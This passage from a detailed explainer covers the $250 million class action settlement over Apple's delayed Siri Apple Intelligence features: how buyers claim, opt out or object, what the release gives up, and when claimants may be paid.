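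Verita first checks postal addresses against the US Postal Service's database of people who have moved, and it can use commercial tracing services to find missing ones. It then sends the emails in waves. The agreement allows about three weeks for the first round, so some buyers may not have heard anything until around 12 October. Verita resends bounced emails when it can find a better address.

The postcards, for people without a known email address, are less certain to arrive. Verita can mail them in phases, starting with the people it is most likely to reach. After each phase it checks how many cards were deliverable and whether website visits and claims rose, and it can stop if more cards would achieve little. Stopping early saves money for claimants, because postage comes out of the settlement fund, but someone with only an old postal address on file may never get a card. Advertisements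 on Google and Facebook, notices in publications and a press release are meant to reach these people.

Buyers can claim without having received a notice, as PhoneArena's *You might receive your share of Apple's $250M settlement earlier than expected* also reports. Receiving a notice doesn't prove that someone qualifies, because the official wording is only that the recipient "may be" a class member, and Verita still has to check the claim.

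### Why claims opened in September and not August

Claims opened on 21 September 2026, three weeks later than Judge Wise had first ordered. The website was live that day and buyers had until 21 December, according to AppleInsider's *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features* (2026). Scribner's guide for Axios, *Here's how iPhone users can get up to $95* (2026), gave the same deadline.

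The July order required Verita to start sending notices within 45 days, by 31 August, and gave buyers 90 days from then to claim, so the claims period would have closed at the end of November. In a court filing on 28 August, with the website still not open, Apple's lawyers proposed starting the notices on Monday 21 September and ending the claims period on Monday 21 December, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri Settlement* (2026). The extra day is probably there because the 90th day, 20 December, is a Sunday.

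Judge Wise told the two sides in her order to recommend a matching extension of the claims deadline if notices could not go out on time. The agreement also lets the lawyers change its dates by written consent, unless the court orders otherwise. The judge presumably accepted the August proposal, because its dates took effect.

The reason for the delay is less clear. Under the main text of the agreement and the judge's order, the 45 days run from preliminary approval, but under a calendar at the back of the agreement, they run from the day Apple sent Verita the customer list. Apple had to send the list by 24 July, so if it did so on time, even the later deadline for the first notices would have been no later than 7 September.

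On 7 December, Lake was still giving 21 December as the claim deadline, and there was no sign of a further extension. The judge can extend the claim period for good cause without sending class members another notice, but the agreement has no provision for late claims. It also sets no time of day for online claims, so leaving one until the last evening would be unwise. The deadline for opting out or objecting is also 21 December.

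### What buyers have to fill in

The form begins with the claimant's name, postal address, email address and telephone number. Claimants then have to identify the phone. The court papers and AARP, which described the online process after it opened, give three ways of doing so:

- **A claim ID and PIN**, for people who have received a notice containing them. The codes presumably let Verita match a claimant to an entry in Apple's list.
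- **The phone's serial number.** Anyone who still has the phone can find it in the settings, under "General" and then "About".
- **The Apple Account email address and the phone number used with the iPhone**, for people who do not have the serial number.

The last option comes from the form attached to the settlement agreement. AARP mentions only the codes and the serial number, so a buyer who has neither may need to ask Verita for help or use the paper form.

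Buyers do not need a receipt. *Apple Intelligence Settlement* (Levine, 2026) says so, and the form in the court papers supports this, since it mentions receipts only as a place to look for the serial number. MacRumors had warned in August, before the website opened, that Verita might require proof of purchase. Claimants do have to accept that their claim is "subject to audit, review, and validation", so Verita could ask for more evidence later, and a receipt is worth keeping.

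Individuals must file a separate form for each phone, so a father who bought four iPhones for his family must file four. A business files a single form, but the employee who signs it must have "personal knowledge of the purchase", which could be awkward for a large company if the person who ordered the phones has left.

Claimants can choose to be paid by PayPal, Venmo, electronic transfer or cheque, according to AARP. Anyone who wants a digital payment has to claim online, because the paper form offers only a cheque.

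The website must provide the claim form and the full notice in English and Spanish, and callers to the helpline can choose either language. People who cannot use the website can ask the helpline for a paper form and a stamped, addressed envelope. They need to request the form early enough to receive it and post it by 21 December.

### The statement about Siri

Claimants must certify when and where they bought the phone and sign a statement that, when they bought it, they "expected to receive a Siri Apple Intelligence feature and did not receive it".

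Buyers must sign the statement about Siri to be paid, but not to be class members, so the settlement also binds buyers who cannot honestly sign it. Unless they opt out, they lose the right to sue Apple over the Siri advertising and get no money. *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval* obscures this difference. It states that the named plaintiffs, "like other Settlement Class Members", had bought their phones expecting a Siri feature, which implies that all 36 million buyers had done so.

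The condition seems reasonable in that the lawsuit is about misleading advertising, and the people paid should be those who could have been misled. But it fits poorly with the price premium the plaintiffs' experts calculated, which they applied to every eligible phone, whether or not the buyer had been looking forward to the new Siri. If the advertising raised the market price, someone who cared only about the camera overpaid as much as someone who wanted the new Siri.

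Apple saves nothing when people decide they cannot sign. The condition only affects how buyers share the money.

It is not a demanding condition. Claimants do not have to say that they saw a particular advert, that Siri was their main reason for buying, or that they would have paid less without it. A buyer who had simply heard that the phone would get a much better Siri, and was expecting it, can sign. Some other cases are harder:

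**Buyers who expected only a small improvement** may have received what they wanted. The agreement does not define "Siri Apple Intelligence feature", and the official notice refers to "certain" features without listing them. The lawsuit concerned the more ambitious functions that Apple postponed. Someone who only wanted to type requests to Siri got that feature and would have trouble saying they did not.

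**Buyers who knew about the delay** are a less clear case. Someone who bought a phone after reading Apple's March 2025 announcement could still have expected the features eventually, but hardly soon. The statement includes no date by which the buyer expected the feature, so read literally, it is probably one these buyers can sign.

**Buyers who have since received the new Siri** through a software update can probably still claim, despite the words "did not receive it". When the two sides agreed on this wording in May 2026, they also recorded that Apple expected to deliver more Siri features later. They are unlikely to have written a condition that Apple's next big update could stop almost everyone from meeting.

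The statement is a little odd for a business, because an employee has to certify that the company "expected to receive" a Siri feature. If a purchasing department ordered 50 phones because the old ones were out of warranty, it is unclear whose expectation counts.

Claimants sign to the best of their "knowledge and belief", not under penalty of perjury, which would make a deliberate lie a crime in itself. The parties agreed to leave out a perjury oath unless the judge required one, and the form she approved does not contain one. The parties do not explain why, but an oath might have deterred honest people who were unsure what they had expected two years earlier. Verita will still reject a claim that contains false information, and knowingly making a false claim for money can still be fraud.

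Verita can check whether a phone exists and when Apple sold it more easily than what a buyer was thinking in 2024. The condition about the buyer's thinking therefore depends mostly on people's honesty and is likely to put off scrupulous buyers more than dishonest ones.

### How Verita looks for false claims

A settlement that pays up to $95 without a receipt is an obvious target for fraud, including large numbers of automated claims. The plaintiffs' lawyers compared three companies' bids on fraud detection as well as price. They chose Verita, and the two sides agreed that Verita would use Covalynt, which also helps it find addresses, to look for fraudulent and ineligible claims. Verita's price includes Covalynt's fee.

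The lawyers' motion names two Covalynt products for this work, ClaimScore and Deep Validation, which it describes as proprietary. The name ClaimScore suggests a rating of how suspicious each claim looks. Claimants cannot tell what might count against them, although publishing the criteria would also help the people Covalynt is trying to catch.

The serial number gives Verita a simpler check because each phone has its own. Two claims with the same number are a mistake, a fraud, or a dispute between two people who both bought the phone. The serial number is weaker evidence of who paid, since anyone who has held the phone can read it off the screen. Verita can also validate claims using the contact details in Apple's records.

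Verita must reject duplicate claims, fraudulent claims, claims from people outside the class, and forms that do not "materially comply" with the instructions, a standard that leaves room for small errors. It must also consult the plaintiffs' lawyers about claims with correctable faults. According to the form, however, an incomplete claim will fail. Filing early gives a buyer more time to find and correct a mistake before the deadline.

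### Who reviews Verita's decisions

Verita has until 31 December, ten days after the deadline, to give lawyers for both sides a report with its decision on each claim and the reason for every rejection. The lawyers then have ten days to discuss any acceptance or rejection that concerns them. Nobody may withhold approval of a claim "without good cause". If the two sides cannot agree about a claim, they put it to Judge Wise when they ask her for final approval.

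If buyers claim for about 2.85 million phones, the number implied by the lawyers' November estimate, the lawyers would have to review 285,000 claims a day to check them all in ten days. They will more likely examine samples and the main reasons for rejection. Neither side has much money at stake in a single decision, because Apple pays a fixed amount and the plaintiffs' lawyers are asking for a percentage of the whole fund, however many claims succeed. In practice, most claimants will depend on Verita and Covalynt getting it right the first time.

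The agreement does not give rejected claimants their own right to appeal. It also rules out legal claims against Verita, Apple or the lawyers over decisions that substantially follow its terms. A claimant who thinks Verita has made a mistake can contact Verita or the plaintiffs' lawyers, who can raise the matter during the review.

### Unofficial claim websites

News of the settlement spread in May, more than four months before the official website opened. Any website that offered to take claims before then was unofficial, and a buyer who filled in a form there still has to file a real claim.

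The official settlement website is SmartphoneAISettlement.com, the address the parties printed in the notice and claim form they filed with the court in May. It is easy to mistake for a fake because it contains neither "Apple" nor "Siri". Typing the address by hand is safer than following a link in an unexpected email, since a fraudster can copy the look of Verita's notices.

Some unofficial sites are harmless guides that send readers to the official one. Services that offer to file the claim are risky, even if they are honest, because the agreement provides payment only for people who "personally submit" their forms. The form in the court papers does not call for a fee, an Apple Account password or a Social Security number, and claimants should treat any website requesting one of these as a scam.

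## What do class members give up, and what other choices do they have?

If the settlement becomes final, everyone still in the class, including people who never filed a claim, will lose the right to sue Apple over the Siri advertising. Buyers who want to keep that right must opt out by 21 December 2026. Those who stay in the class can object by the same date if they think the terms are unfair.

### Which claims end

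Class members give up their claims through a clause called the release. In the settlement agreement that Clarkson Law Firm filed, the release covers claims that "relate to the same facts" as the lawsuit over the eligible iPhones, and any others that the plaintiffs could have made in their final complaint. A class member therefore cannot sue again over a phone that came without the promised Siri, whether for fraud, breach of contract or a violation of state consumer law.

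The release protects Apple's directors, employees, contractors and insurers as well as the company, so a class member could not sue an executive such as Craig Federighi instead. It also binds class members' spouses and heirs.

The release takes effect on the agreement's "Effective Date", which comes only after final approval and any appeals. It ends claims that arose at any time before that date, even outside the class period. A class member therefore probably could not sue Apple for continuing to delay the Siri features after March 2025. If the settlement never becomes final, class members keep their claims.

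Some buyers may give up claims over a phone they cannot be paid for. The agreement defines "Eligible Devices" by model, with no purchase dates. Someone who bought one iPhone 16 in February 2025 and another in April can claim only for the first, but the release, read literally, covers both. Someone who bought only in April is not in the class and gives up nothing.

Whether a class member keeps a claim over an iPad or Mac is less clear. The release refers to the eligible iPhones, which suggests that such a claim survives, but Apple could argue that it is barred because the plaintiffs could have included it in the same complaint.

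The agreement lets class members keep claims for bodily or personal injury, property damage, product liability, and enforcement of the settlement itself. If an iPhone battery caught fire, the owner could still sue over the burns and the damaged furniture. The agreement does not list ordinary warranty claims, such as one for a broken camera, but these have nothing to do with the Siri advertising, so the release should not affect them.

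### Unknown claims and section 1542

The release includes claims that class members do not know they have. Under Section 1542 of the California Civil Code, a general release normally does not cover claims that the people signing it did not know about or suspect at the time, if knowing would have materially affected their decision to settle. Class members waive that protection, along with any similar rule in other states.

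Class members agree that the release will stand even if new facts emerge. If an internal email surfaced in 2028 proving that Apple had no working version of the new Siri in June 2024, as the plaintiffs allege, class members could not use it to reopen the case or ask for more money.

The waiver applies only to unknown claims within the scope of the release, so a buyer who discovered a hidden battery defect in the phone in 2028 could still sue over it.

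Apple wants this term because it is paying to end the dispute, and without the waiver the dispute could start again if a new document emerged. Buyers take a risk by giving up claims without having seen the evidence. The plaintiffs' lawyers reduced that risk by checking some of Apple's evidence before they signed, but class members have to rely on the lawyers' judgement.

### The four choices

The table below assumes that the settlement becomes final.

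| Choice | Payment | Right to sue Apple over the Siri advertising | Right to be heard by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| File a claim | Yes, if the claim is valid | Lost | Only by also objecting |
| Opt out | None | Kept | None |
| Object | Only by also filing a claim | Lost | Yes, in writing and, on request, at the hearing |
| Do nothing | None | Lost | None |

**A buyer who does nothing gets no money and still gives up the right to sue.** This will probably be the most common outcome. If the lawyers' November estimate is right, more than nine in ten eligible phones will go unclaimed.

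According to the official notice, class members keep the right to sue only if they opt out. But beside the option of filing a claim, the notice says that class members will give up rights "by receiving a payment." That could mislead someone who reads only that line into thinking they can keep the right to sue by refusing the money.

### How to opt out

A buyer opts out by sending Verita a signed request for exclusion. The agreement and its attached draft notice mention only post, but the July order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California also allows email, to an address on the settlement website. A posted request must be postmarked by 21 December and sent to P.O. Box 301132, Los Angeles, CA 90030-1132. The envelope should be addressed to the "Settlement Administrator" and marked with the name of the case.

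The agreement and the order also differ slightly on what the request must contain. The order requires an email address, for example, while the agreement requires a telephone number and a date. A request with all of the following would satisfy both:

- the buyer's name, postal address, email address and telephone number
- the name of the case (*Landsheft, et al. v. Apple Inc.*) and its number (5:25-cv-02668)
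- a clear statement that the buyer wants to "opt out" of the settlement
- the buyer's own signature and the date

The signature requirement applies to emails too, so attaching a signed letter is safer than typing a name at the bottom of the message.

People can opt out only for themselves, though the agreement lets authorised representatives sign for minors and companies. Both documents bar "mass" opt-outs, so each of a law firm's clients would have to make an individual request.

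Opting out applies to all of a person's phones, so someone who bought four eligible iPhones cannot claim for three and sue over the fourth. If a buyer sends Verita both a claim and a timely opt-out request, the opt-out overrides the claim unless the buyer withdraws it.

### Is opting out worth it?

Opting out to sue Apple is almost certainly not worthwhile for someone with one phone. Lake reports that the lawyers expect the settlement to pay at least the estimated average loss of $61.06. A buyer who opted out, sued and won that amount would be no better off than someone who had filled in a claim form, even before paying any legal costs.

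The buyer would also have to win. Apple has already argued that the plaintiffs did not properly explain which statements they relied on, and it would no doubt argue the same against an individual. Proving the size of the loss could be even harder, since one buyer could hardly afford a study like the one by the plaintiffs' experts. People who opt out sue at their own expense, and a few hours of a lawyer's time would cost more than the claim is worth.

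Suing in small-claims court would be cheaper because people usually appear there without a lawyer. Some state consumer laws allow a successful plaintiff to recover a fixed minimum or a multiple of the loss. If a buyer had an even chance of winning three times the average loss, or $183, the claim would be worth about $92 on average, roughly $30 more than the likely settlement payment. A filing fee and a day off work could easily use up that difference.

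By the experts' average estimate, a company that bought 10,000 phones would have lost about $610,000, enough to justify hiring a lawyer. But the settlement would pay it about the same amount if it could make valid claims for all the phones, so it would benefit from opting out only if it expected to win considerably more than the experts' estimate. Winning that much would be harder because some consumer-protection laws do not cover business purchases.

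Buyers who cannot honestly state that they expected a new Siri feature cannot claim a payment, so they give up no money by opting out. But the right to sue Apple that they would keep is probably worth little, because they would struggle to convince a court that the Siri advertising had misled them. Opting out makes most sense for someone who has unusually strong evidence of a larger loss, or who cares more about taking Apple to court than about the money.

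### Apple's right to cancel the deal

Apple can cancel the settlement if too many people opt out. The two sides agreed on a threshold and gave it to the judge confidentially. Verita must tell the lawyers by 28 December how many valid opt-outs it has received. If the number exceeds the threshold, Apple has until 10 January 2027, 20 days after the opt-out deadline, to cancel by written notice. If Apple doesn't cancel by then, it must go ahead with the settlement.

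Apple presumably wanted this right because opt-outs do not reduce the $250 million. Without the right, Apple might have to pay the full amount and still face lawsuits from many buyers. Keeping the number secret makes it harder for anyone to organise just enough opt-outs to threaten the deal and then demand money to withdraw them.

If Apple canceled the settlement, nobody would receive a payment and the lawsuit would resume where it stopped, with Apple's motion to dismiss still undecided. Apple would get back what it had paid into the fund, except for money already spent on administration.

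The opt-out threshold could be low, so cancellation is possible. But a large number of opt-outs is unlikely, because individual claims are small and each person has to send a separate signed request. The agreement does not give Apple a similar right to cancel if too many people file claims or object.

### How to object

Class members can object to the settlement as a whole, the way it divides the money, the lawyers' fees and expenses, or the awards to the named plaintiffs. Objectors can still file claims, and Verita must treat those claims like any others. An objector who wants to be paid if the judge approves the settlement should submit both the objection and a claim by 21 December. People who opt out cannot object.

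Judge Wise can approve or reject the settlement, but she cannot order Apple to pay more. If an objector persuaded her to reject it, the lawsuit would continue and no one would be paid under the agreement, unless the two sides negotiated changes that she accepted. An objection to the lawyers' fees carries less risk for claimants, because she can award less than the lawyers requested without changing the rest of the settlement, and the difference would stay in the fund.

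Objections go to the court and not to Verita. A class member can file one through the court's electronic system or post it to the Robert F. Peckham Federal Building, 280 South First Street, Courtroom 3, 5th Floor, San Jose, California 95113. The draft notice also allows people to file in person at any of the court's locations. The objection must include:

- the full name, postal address, telephone number and email address of the objector and of any lawyer representing them
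- the case name and number
- enough information to show that the objector is a class member
- the detailed reasons for the objection, with any supporting evidence
- whether the objection concerns only the objector, part of the class or everyone
- every case in which the objector or their lawyer has objected to a settlement in the past five years
- the objector's own signature and the date

The list of past cases helps the judge identify professional objectors, who file objections to many settlements hoping the lawyers will pay them to withdraw. As with opt-outs, the agreement requires each person to object individually.

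Under the agreement, electronic objections are due by 5 p.m. Pacific time on the last day. For mailed objections, one sentence of the order accepts a postmark "by" the deadline, but another requires a postmark "prior to" it. Mailing an objection by Saturday 19 December would satisfy both.

Objectors do not have to attend the final approval hearing, which Lake reports is scheduled for 24 February 2027. Those who want to speak must request this in their written objection. A lawyer who plans to speak for an objector must also notify the court at least 14 days before the hearing, so by 10 February on that schedule.

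A class member who does not make a valid written objection also loses the right to appeal the settlement's approval. This includes someone who files a claim in December and later decides the terms are unfair.

### The shareholder lawsuits

The settlement does not affect two lawsuits by Apple shareholders, which the agreement names as exceptions to the release. The release covers claims that are "class, individual, or derivative in nature", and some class members also own Apple shares. Without the exceptions, Apple might have argued that these investors had given up claims over their shares by buying an iPhone. A class member who owns shares can take the settlement payment and still benefit from either shareholder case. But the exceptions cover only those two cases, so Apple might still make that argument against an investor who brought a separate lawsuit.

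**The securities suit** is a class action for investors who say misleading statements led them to pay too much for Apple shares. A police pension plan filed it on 25 July 2025, according to *City of Coral Springs Police Officers’ Pension Plan v. Apple Inc*, a case page by the plan's law firm, BLB&G. The National Pension Service, which runs South Korea's public pension fund, is now the plaintiff. Its new complaint, filed on 28 January 2026, names Apple and five current or former executives, including Tim Cook and Federighi.

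The investors allege that Apple "barely possessed a working prototype" of the new Siri when it announced the features, and that it used video mock-ups to show technology that did not exist, according to the law firm's summary in KTMC's *Apple, Inc*. They say the share price fell sharply once Apple announced the delay in March 2025. In a claim unrelated to Siri, the investors also accuse Apple of misleading them about whether it was obeying a court order, won by the games company Epic, to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying.

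On 25 February 2026, Apple asked Judge Wise, who also oversees this case, to dismiss it. Apple argued that there was no proof it knew in June 2024 that the two Siri features would take longer than expected, according to Firstpost's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction* (2026), a Reuters report. This argument matters more here than in the buyers' lawsuit because securities fraud requires proof that the defendant knew a statement was misleading or was reckless about it. Both sides had finished their written arguments by August 2026, and the judge does not appear to have ruled yet.

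The investors cannot use the $250 million settlement to prove their allegations, because both the agreement and the judge's order bar its use as evidence that Apple did anything wrong.

**The derivative suit** is *In re Apple Inc. AI Derivative Litigation* (No. 5:25-cv-05364-NW). In a derivative suit, shareholders sue on behalf of the company, usually accusing its directors or executives of harming it. Any damages go to the company, not directly to the shareholders. The case title suggests a dispute over Apple's handling of AI, but the settlement agreement gives only the name and number, not the allegations or the stage the case has reached. The case was apparently still open in May 2026, when the parties listed it as an exception.

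### Buyers outside the United States

People who live outside the United States or bought their iPhones abroad are not in the class, so the settlement does not affect their consumer claims. Someone who saw the same Siri advertising in Canada and bought an iPhone 16 there gets no payment, but keeps any claims against Apple without having to opt out. Canadian law determines whether that buyer can recover money from Apple.

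## What has the court decided, and when will people be paid?

Judge Wise has given the settlement preliminary approval but has not yet decided whether it is fair enough to bind the class. She is due to hold a hearing on that question on 24 February 2027. If she approves the settlement that day and nobody appeals, claimants should get their money by about 25 May 2027. An appeal could delay payment by a year or more.

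### Why a judge has to approve the settlement

Rule 23(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a judge to approve a class action settlement, whereas people who sue only for themselves can usually settle on any terms they like. Approval is required because the lawyers who negotiate the deal want their fee as well as a good result for the class, and they may prefer a modest settlement now to years of work on a case they could lose. Most class members have too little money at stake to check the terms themselves.

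The judge reviews the deal twice. At the first stage, she asks whether she "will likely be able to" approve it and certify the class. This check keeps the parties from spending millions of dollars on notices for a settlement that is unlikely to be approved. The check is limited because the judge relies mostly on papers from two sides that both want the deal.

At the second stage she can approve the settlement only if she finds it "fair, reasonable, and adequate". She considers how well the plaintiffs and their lawyers represented the class, whether the two sides negotiated as real opponents, and whether the terms treat class members fairly compared with one another. She also weighs what the class gets against the cost, risk and delay of a trial. As part of that, she looks at the lawyers' fees, when they are paid, and any side agreement, such as Apple's confidential opt-out threshold. By then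 she will know how many people have filed claims, opted out and objected.

The Class Action Fairness Act required Apple to notify federal and state officials of the proposed settlement, so a state attorney general who thinks it is a bad deal for consumers can tell the court. Apple pays for that notice separately from the $250 million.

### Why early settlements get closer scrutiny

The parties settled before any judge had certified a class for trial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, requires judges to examine such settlements more closely for signs that the lawyers put their own interests first. This is because no judge has found that these lawyers and plaintiffs are fit to represent everyone else, and because the lawyers have less bargaining power when they cannot be sure of taking the whole class's claims to trial.

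The appeals court enforced this requirement in the case over Apple's iPhone slowdown settlement. Judge Edward Davila approved that settlement in March 2021, but the Ninth Circuit set his approval aside in September 2022 because he had presumed that a deal negotiated at arm's length was fair instead of applying the stricter test. Davila reviewed the settlement again and approved it in February 2023 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Renewed Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*).

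In the Siri case, then, Judge Wise cannot approve the deal merely because a retired judge mediated it. In a 2011 case about Bluetooth headsets, the Ninth Circuit listed three warning signs of a deal that serves the lawyers too well:

- The lawyers' fees are out of proportion to what the class receives.
- The defendant promises not to challenge the fees.
- Any fees the judge disallows go back to the defendant and not to the class.

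Under the settlement agreement that Clarkson Law Firm filed, Apple kept the right to oppose the lawyers' fee request, and any fees the judge disallows stay in the fund. The lawyers are asking for $70 million, and whether that is out of proportion is open to argument.

### What happened between May and July 2026

On 5 May 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked Judge Wise for preliminary approval. Some news reports that week wrongly said she had already given it. MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026) made this error on the day of the filing and told readers to expect the first notices within 45 days, or by 19 June. Fortune (2026) repeated the error on 8 May.

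With their request, the lawyers filed a draft order for the judge to sign, which is easy to mistake for a ruling. The *[Proposed] Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) states that the court "hereby GRANTS preliminary approval", but the signature line and the date of the final hearing are blank. The 45 days for sending notices would start only when she signed.

IBTimes UK and The Washington Times (2026) both wrongly reported that the final hearing would take place on 17 June, which was the date first set for the preliminary hearing. The Washington Examiner's *Apple reaches $250 million settlement with customers over AI capabilities* correctly reported that the deal still needed Judge Wise's approval at a hearing scheduled for 17 June.

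The preliminary hearing eventually took place on 8 July. MacRumors' *'Siri AI' Lawsuit Update* (2026) reported the next day that the judge had not yet ruled. She signed the order on 17 July.

### What Judge Wise added to the draft

Most of the signed order matches the plaintiffs' lawyers' draft word for word, and "[PROPOSED]" still appears at the foot of each page. Judges often sign the parties' drafts with changes. As a result, many of the findings here are in the lawyers' words, including the finding that the negotiations were "serious, informed, non-collusive". The judge's additions are better evidence of what she thought important.

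According to the July order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, five of the original plaintiffs opposed the deal on 19 May. Judge Wise added a paragraph rejecting their request for subclasses. She also added a requirement to tell the court if any class member would get more than $95, and a ban on paying claims before final approval.

The ban changes little in practice because the agreement already delays payment until final approval. But anyone who paid claimants early would be violating a court order as well as the agreement.

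The court's approval is preliminary and "subject to further consideration" at the final hearing. A sentence near the start of the order, one page before the order makes this clear, could mislead a reader because it says that the court "finds that the Settlement is fair, adequate, and reasonable", which sounds like a final decision.

Since 17 July, the order has also barred class members from starting or continuing their own lawsuits against Apple over the claims in the settlement, unless they opt out.

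### The final hearing is in February 2027, not September

The signed order set the final hearing for 29 September 2027, but Judge Wise has since brought it forward to 24 February 2027. MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026) reported on 17 August that she had set the new date the previous week, and Lake still gave that date on 7 December.

Guides written in July are therefore out of date. 9to5Mac, for example, said cheques would not go out until at least 60 days after the September hearing. On the old schedule, claimants could have expected payment by about 28 December 2027 if nobody appealed.

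The agreement calls for at least 60 days between the objection deadline, 21 December, and the final hearing, 24 February. Those dates are 65 days apart, so if the judge extended the deadline by more than five days, she would probably have to postpone the hearing too. She can move the hearing without sending class members another notice, so the official website is the best place to check the date.

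### When claimants could be paid

Payments can't start until the Effective Date, when the time for appeals has run out. People normally have 30 days to appeal a federal civil judgment. Verita has up to 60 days from the Effective Date to pay.

The table below shows the schedule if Judge Wise approves everything, including the lawyers' fees, on the day of the hearing and nobody appeals. The dates after the hearing are calculated from the time limits in the agreement.

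| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2026 | Claims, opt-outs and objections |
| 20 January 2027 | The plaintiffs' request for final approval |
| 17 February 2027 | Replies to any objections |
| 24 February 2027 | Final approval hearing |
| 26 March 2027 | Any appeal |
| About 26 April 2027 | Apple's payment of the rest of the $250 million |
| About 25 May 2027 | Payments to claimants |

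Verita could pay before 25 May, because it doesn't have to wait the full 60 days. But it cannot pay claimants until Apple has sent the money, and Apple has until late April to do so. Payments could also arrive a little after 25 May, since the agreement allows Verita to pay "as soon as practicable thereafter" if it misses the 60-day deadline.

This schedule is optimistic because it depends on the judge ruling on the day of the February hearing. She took nine days to rule after the preliminary hearing, and the same delay this time would move the payment deadline to early June.

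Some judges take much longer. In AT&T's data breach settlement, the final hearing was on 15 January 2026, and the court in Texas was still considering whether to approve the deal more than three months later, on 23 April, according to the official settlement website, *In Re: AT&T Inc. Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2026). If Judge Wise took that long, the deadline for paying claimants would be about the end of August 2027.

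Apple's Siri privacy settlement is a closer comparison because it was in the same court. Judge White gave it final approval on 4 September 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Apple's $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod*, 2025), and payments began 20 weeks later, on 23 January 2026. The same interval after a February approval would mean payment in mid-July 2027. Settlement terms vary, but the comparison suggests that summer 2027 is realistic even without a long appeal.

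### What an appeal would do

An appeal would keep the settlement from taking effect until the appeal was finally resolved. Even if the approval was upheld, claimants would not be paid immediately. The losing side normally has 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, and under the agreement, claimants would also have to wait for that period to end.

If someone appealed and the Ninth Circuit upheld the settlement on 24 February 2028, a year after final approval, the time for going to the Supreme Court would end on 24 May. Verita would then have until about 23 July to pay.

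The iPhone slowdown case, a large Apple settlement in the same court, took even longer. Nearly three years passed between Judge Davila's first approval in March 2021 and the payments to claimants in January 2024. A similar delay in the Siri advertising case would push payment to about the end of 2029, though that is far from the most likely outcome.

An appeal over the lawyers' fees alone would also delay payments to claimants. Under the agreement, a fee dispute cannot cancel the settlement or delay when the judgment becomes final, but the Effective Date "shall not occur" until the dispute is over.

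The same rule applies if the judge rules on fees after approving the settlement. If she approved the settlement in February but did not rule on fees until May, claimants would have to wait until the time to appeal the May ruling had passed.

Apple and the plaintiffs can agree in writing to treat the settlement as effective during an appeal. Neither has to agree, and Apple would have good reason to refuse. If Verita paid the claimants and the appeals court then overturned the approval, Apple could face the lawsuit again after most of the settlement money was gone.

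It is too early to know how likely an appeal is. Only class members who have filed a valid objection can appeal, so the number of objections will be the first indication. The five plaintiffs who opposed preliminary approval are obvious candidates to appeal, but the judge has already rejected their main argument.

### When Apple pays, and why the lawyers may be paid first

Apple pays the $250 million in three parts. The first, the $5,444,056 for notices and administration, was due by mid-August 2026.

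The second part will cover the lawyers' fees and expenses. Apple must pay it within 30 days of the judge's order on fees, even if someone has appealed. Verita then passes the money to the lawyers within two business days. If Judge Wise ruled on 24 February, the lawyers could be paid by 30 March, about eight weeks before the deadline for paying claimants. If there were an appeal, the lawyers could be paid years before the claimants.

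Apple must pay the rest of the money, about $174 million if the judge awards the full fees and expenses, within 30 days of the Effective Date, or a year after final approval if an appeal is still going on. The one-year limit would protect claimants if Apple later became unable to pay, though that risk is tiny for a company of its size. Claimants would still have to wait for the appeal to end before receiving anything.

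There is a practical argument for paying lawyers before their clients, though it looks unfair. If the lawyers had to wait for every appeal to finish, professional objectors would have more power to demand money for dropping a weak one. But lawyers who have already been paid have less reason to move the case along quickly.

Under the agreement, the lawyers must sign a promise to repay some or all of their award if a court later reduces or cancels it. They also intend to ask the judge to hold back 10 per cent of their fee until the case is closed, in line with her standing order. That would be $7 million on a fee of $70 million.

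The agreement lets Judge Wise change when the lawyers are paid without affecting the rest of the settlement, so she could make them wait as long as the claimants. Unlike the lawyers, the 65 named plaintiffs have the same payment deadline as claimants, 60 days after the Effective Date.

### What happens if the judge refuses approval

A refusal would not necessarily end the settlement. Both sides have promised to discuss the judge's concerns in good faith and look for changes that would satisfy her. If she objected to a detail, such as what happens to leftover money, they could probably fix it fairly quickly. A change to who is in the class or what they give up might require new notices, which would delay payment by months.

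If the parties could not agree on changes, or Judge Wise rejected those too, the settlement would be void and Apple would get its unspent money back within 30 days. As with a cancellation by Apple, claimants would get nothing, even if Verita had already accepted their claims, and the lawsuit would resume. The plaintiffs would then have to defeat Apple's motion to dismiss and persuade the judge to certify a class for trial.

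Judge Wise seems unlikely to reject the settlement, because judges rarely do so at the final stage after approving it at the first, and she has already dismissed one serious objection. But she has not yet ruled on the fees or seen the final numbers of claims, opt-outs and objections.

### How long cheques stay valid

Claimants who choose a cheque will have 120 days from the date of issue to cash it. Verita is supposed to contact people who haven't cashed theirs after 60 days, but only if the cost is reasonable.

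A cheque is void 120 days after it is issued, and the claimant then has 30 days to ask for a new one. A claimant who neither cashes the cheque nor asks for a replacement in time loses the money. For a cheque issued on 25 May 2027, the last day to cash it would be 22 September, and the last day to request a replacement would be 22 October.

The agreement applies the 120-day limit to electronic cheques as well as paper ones. Payments will probably go out at least five months after the claim deadline, and an appeal could delay them much longer. Claimants who move or change their email address before then should tell Verita.

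## Is $250 million a fair amount?

The settlement is about 11 per cent of what the plaintiffs' experts estimate buyers overpaid. That share is low, but the lawyers had good reason to accept it, because the case could have ended with buyers getting nothing. Their fee of up to $70 million is harder to justify.

### What buyers say they lost

The phones worked, so the plaintiffs measure their loss by the price premium rather than the cost of a repair. If a phone sold for $1,110 but would have sold for $1,049 without the advertising, the buyer lost $61, even if they never used Siri.

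This theory suits a class action because one calculation covers everyone. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show that they can measure damages across the whole class with a method that matches the wrong they allege. An estimate of what buyers paid for everything new in the iPhone 16 would fail that test, because the lawsuit was only about Siri. *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval* cites several Ninth Circuit decisions to show that courts accept the price premium as a measure of loss. The premium is hard to calculate because Apple never sold the same phone with and without the promise of a better Siri.

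### How the survey put a price on Siri

Steven Gaskin, the plaintiffs' survey expert, used choice-based conjoint analysis, a method from market research. People choose between products that differ in price and features, and the researcher works out from their choices what each feature is worth. A simple invented question might offer these three phones:

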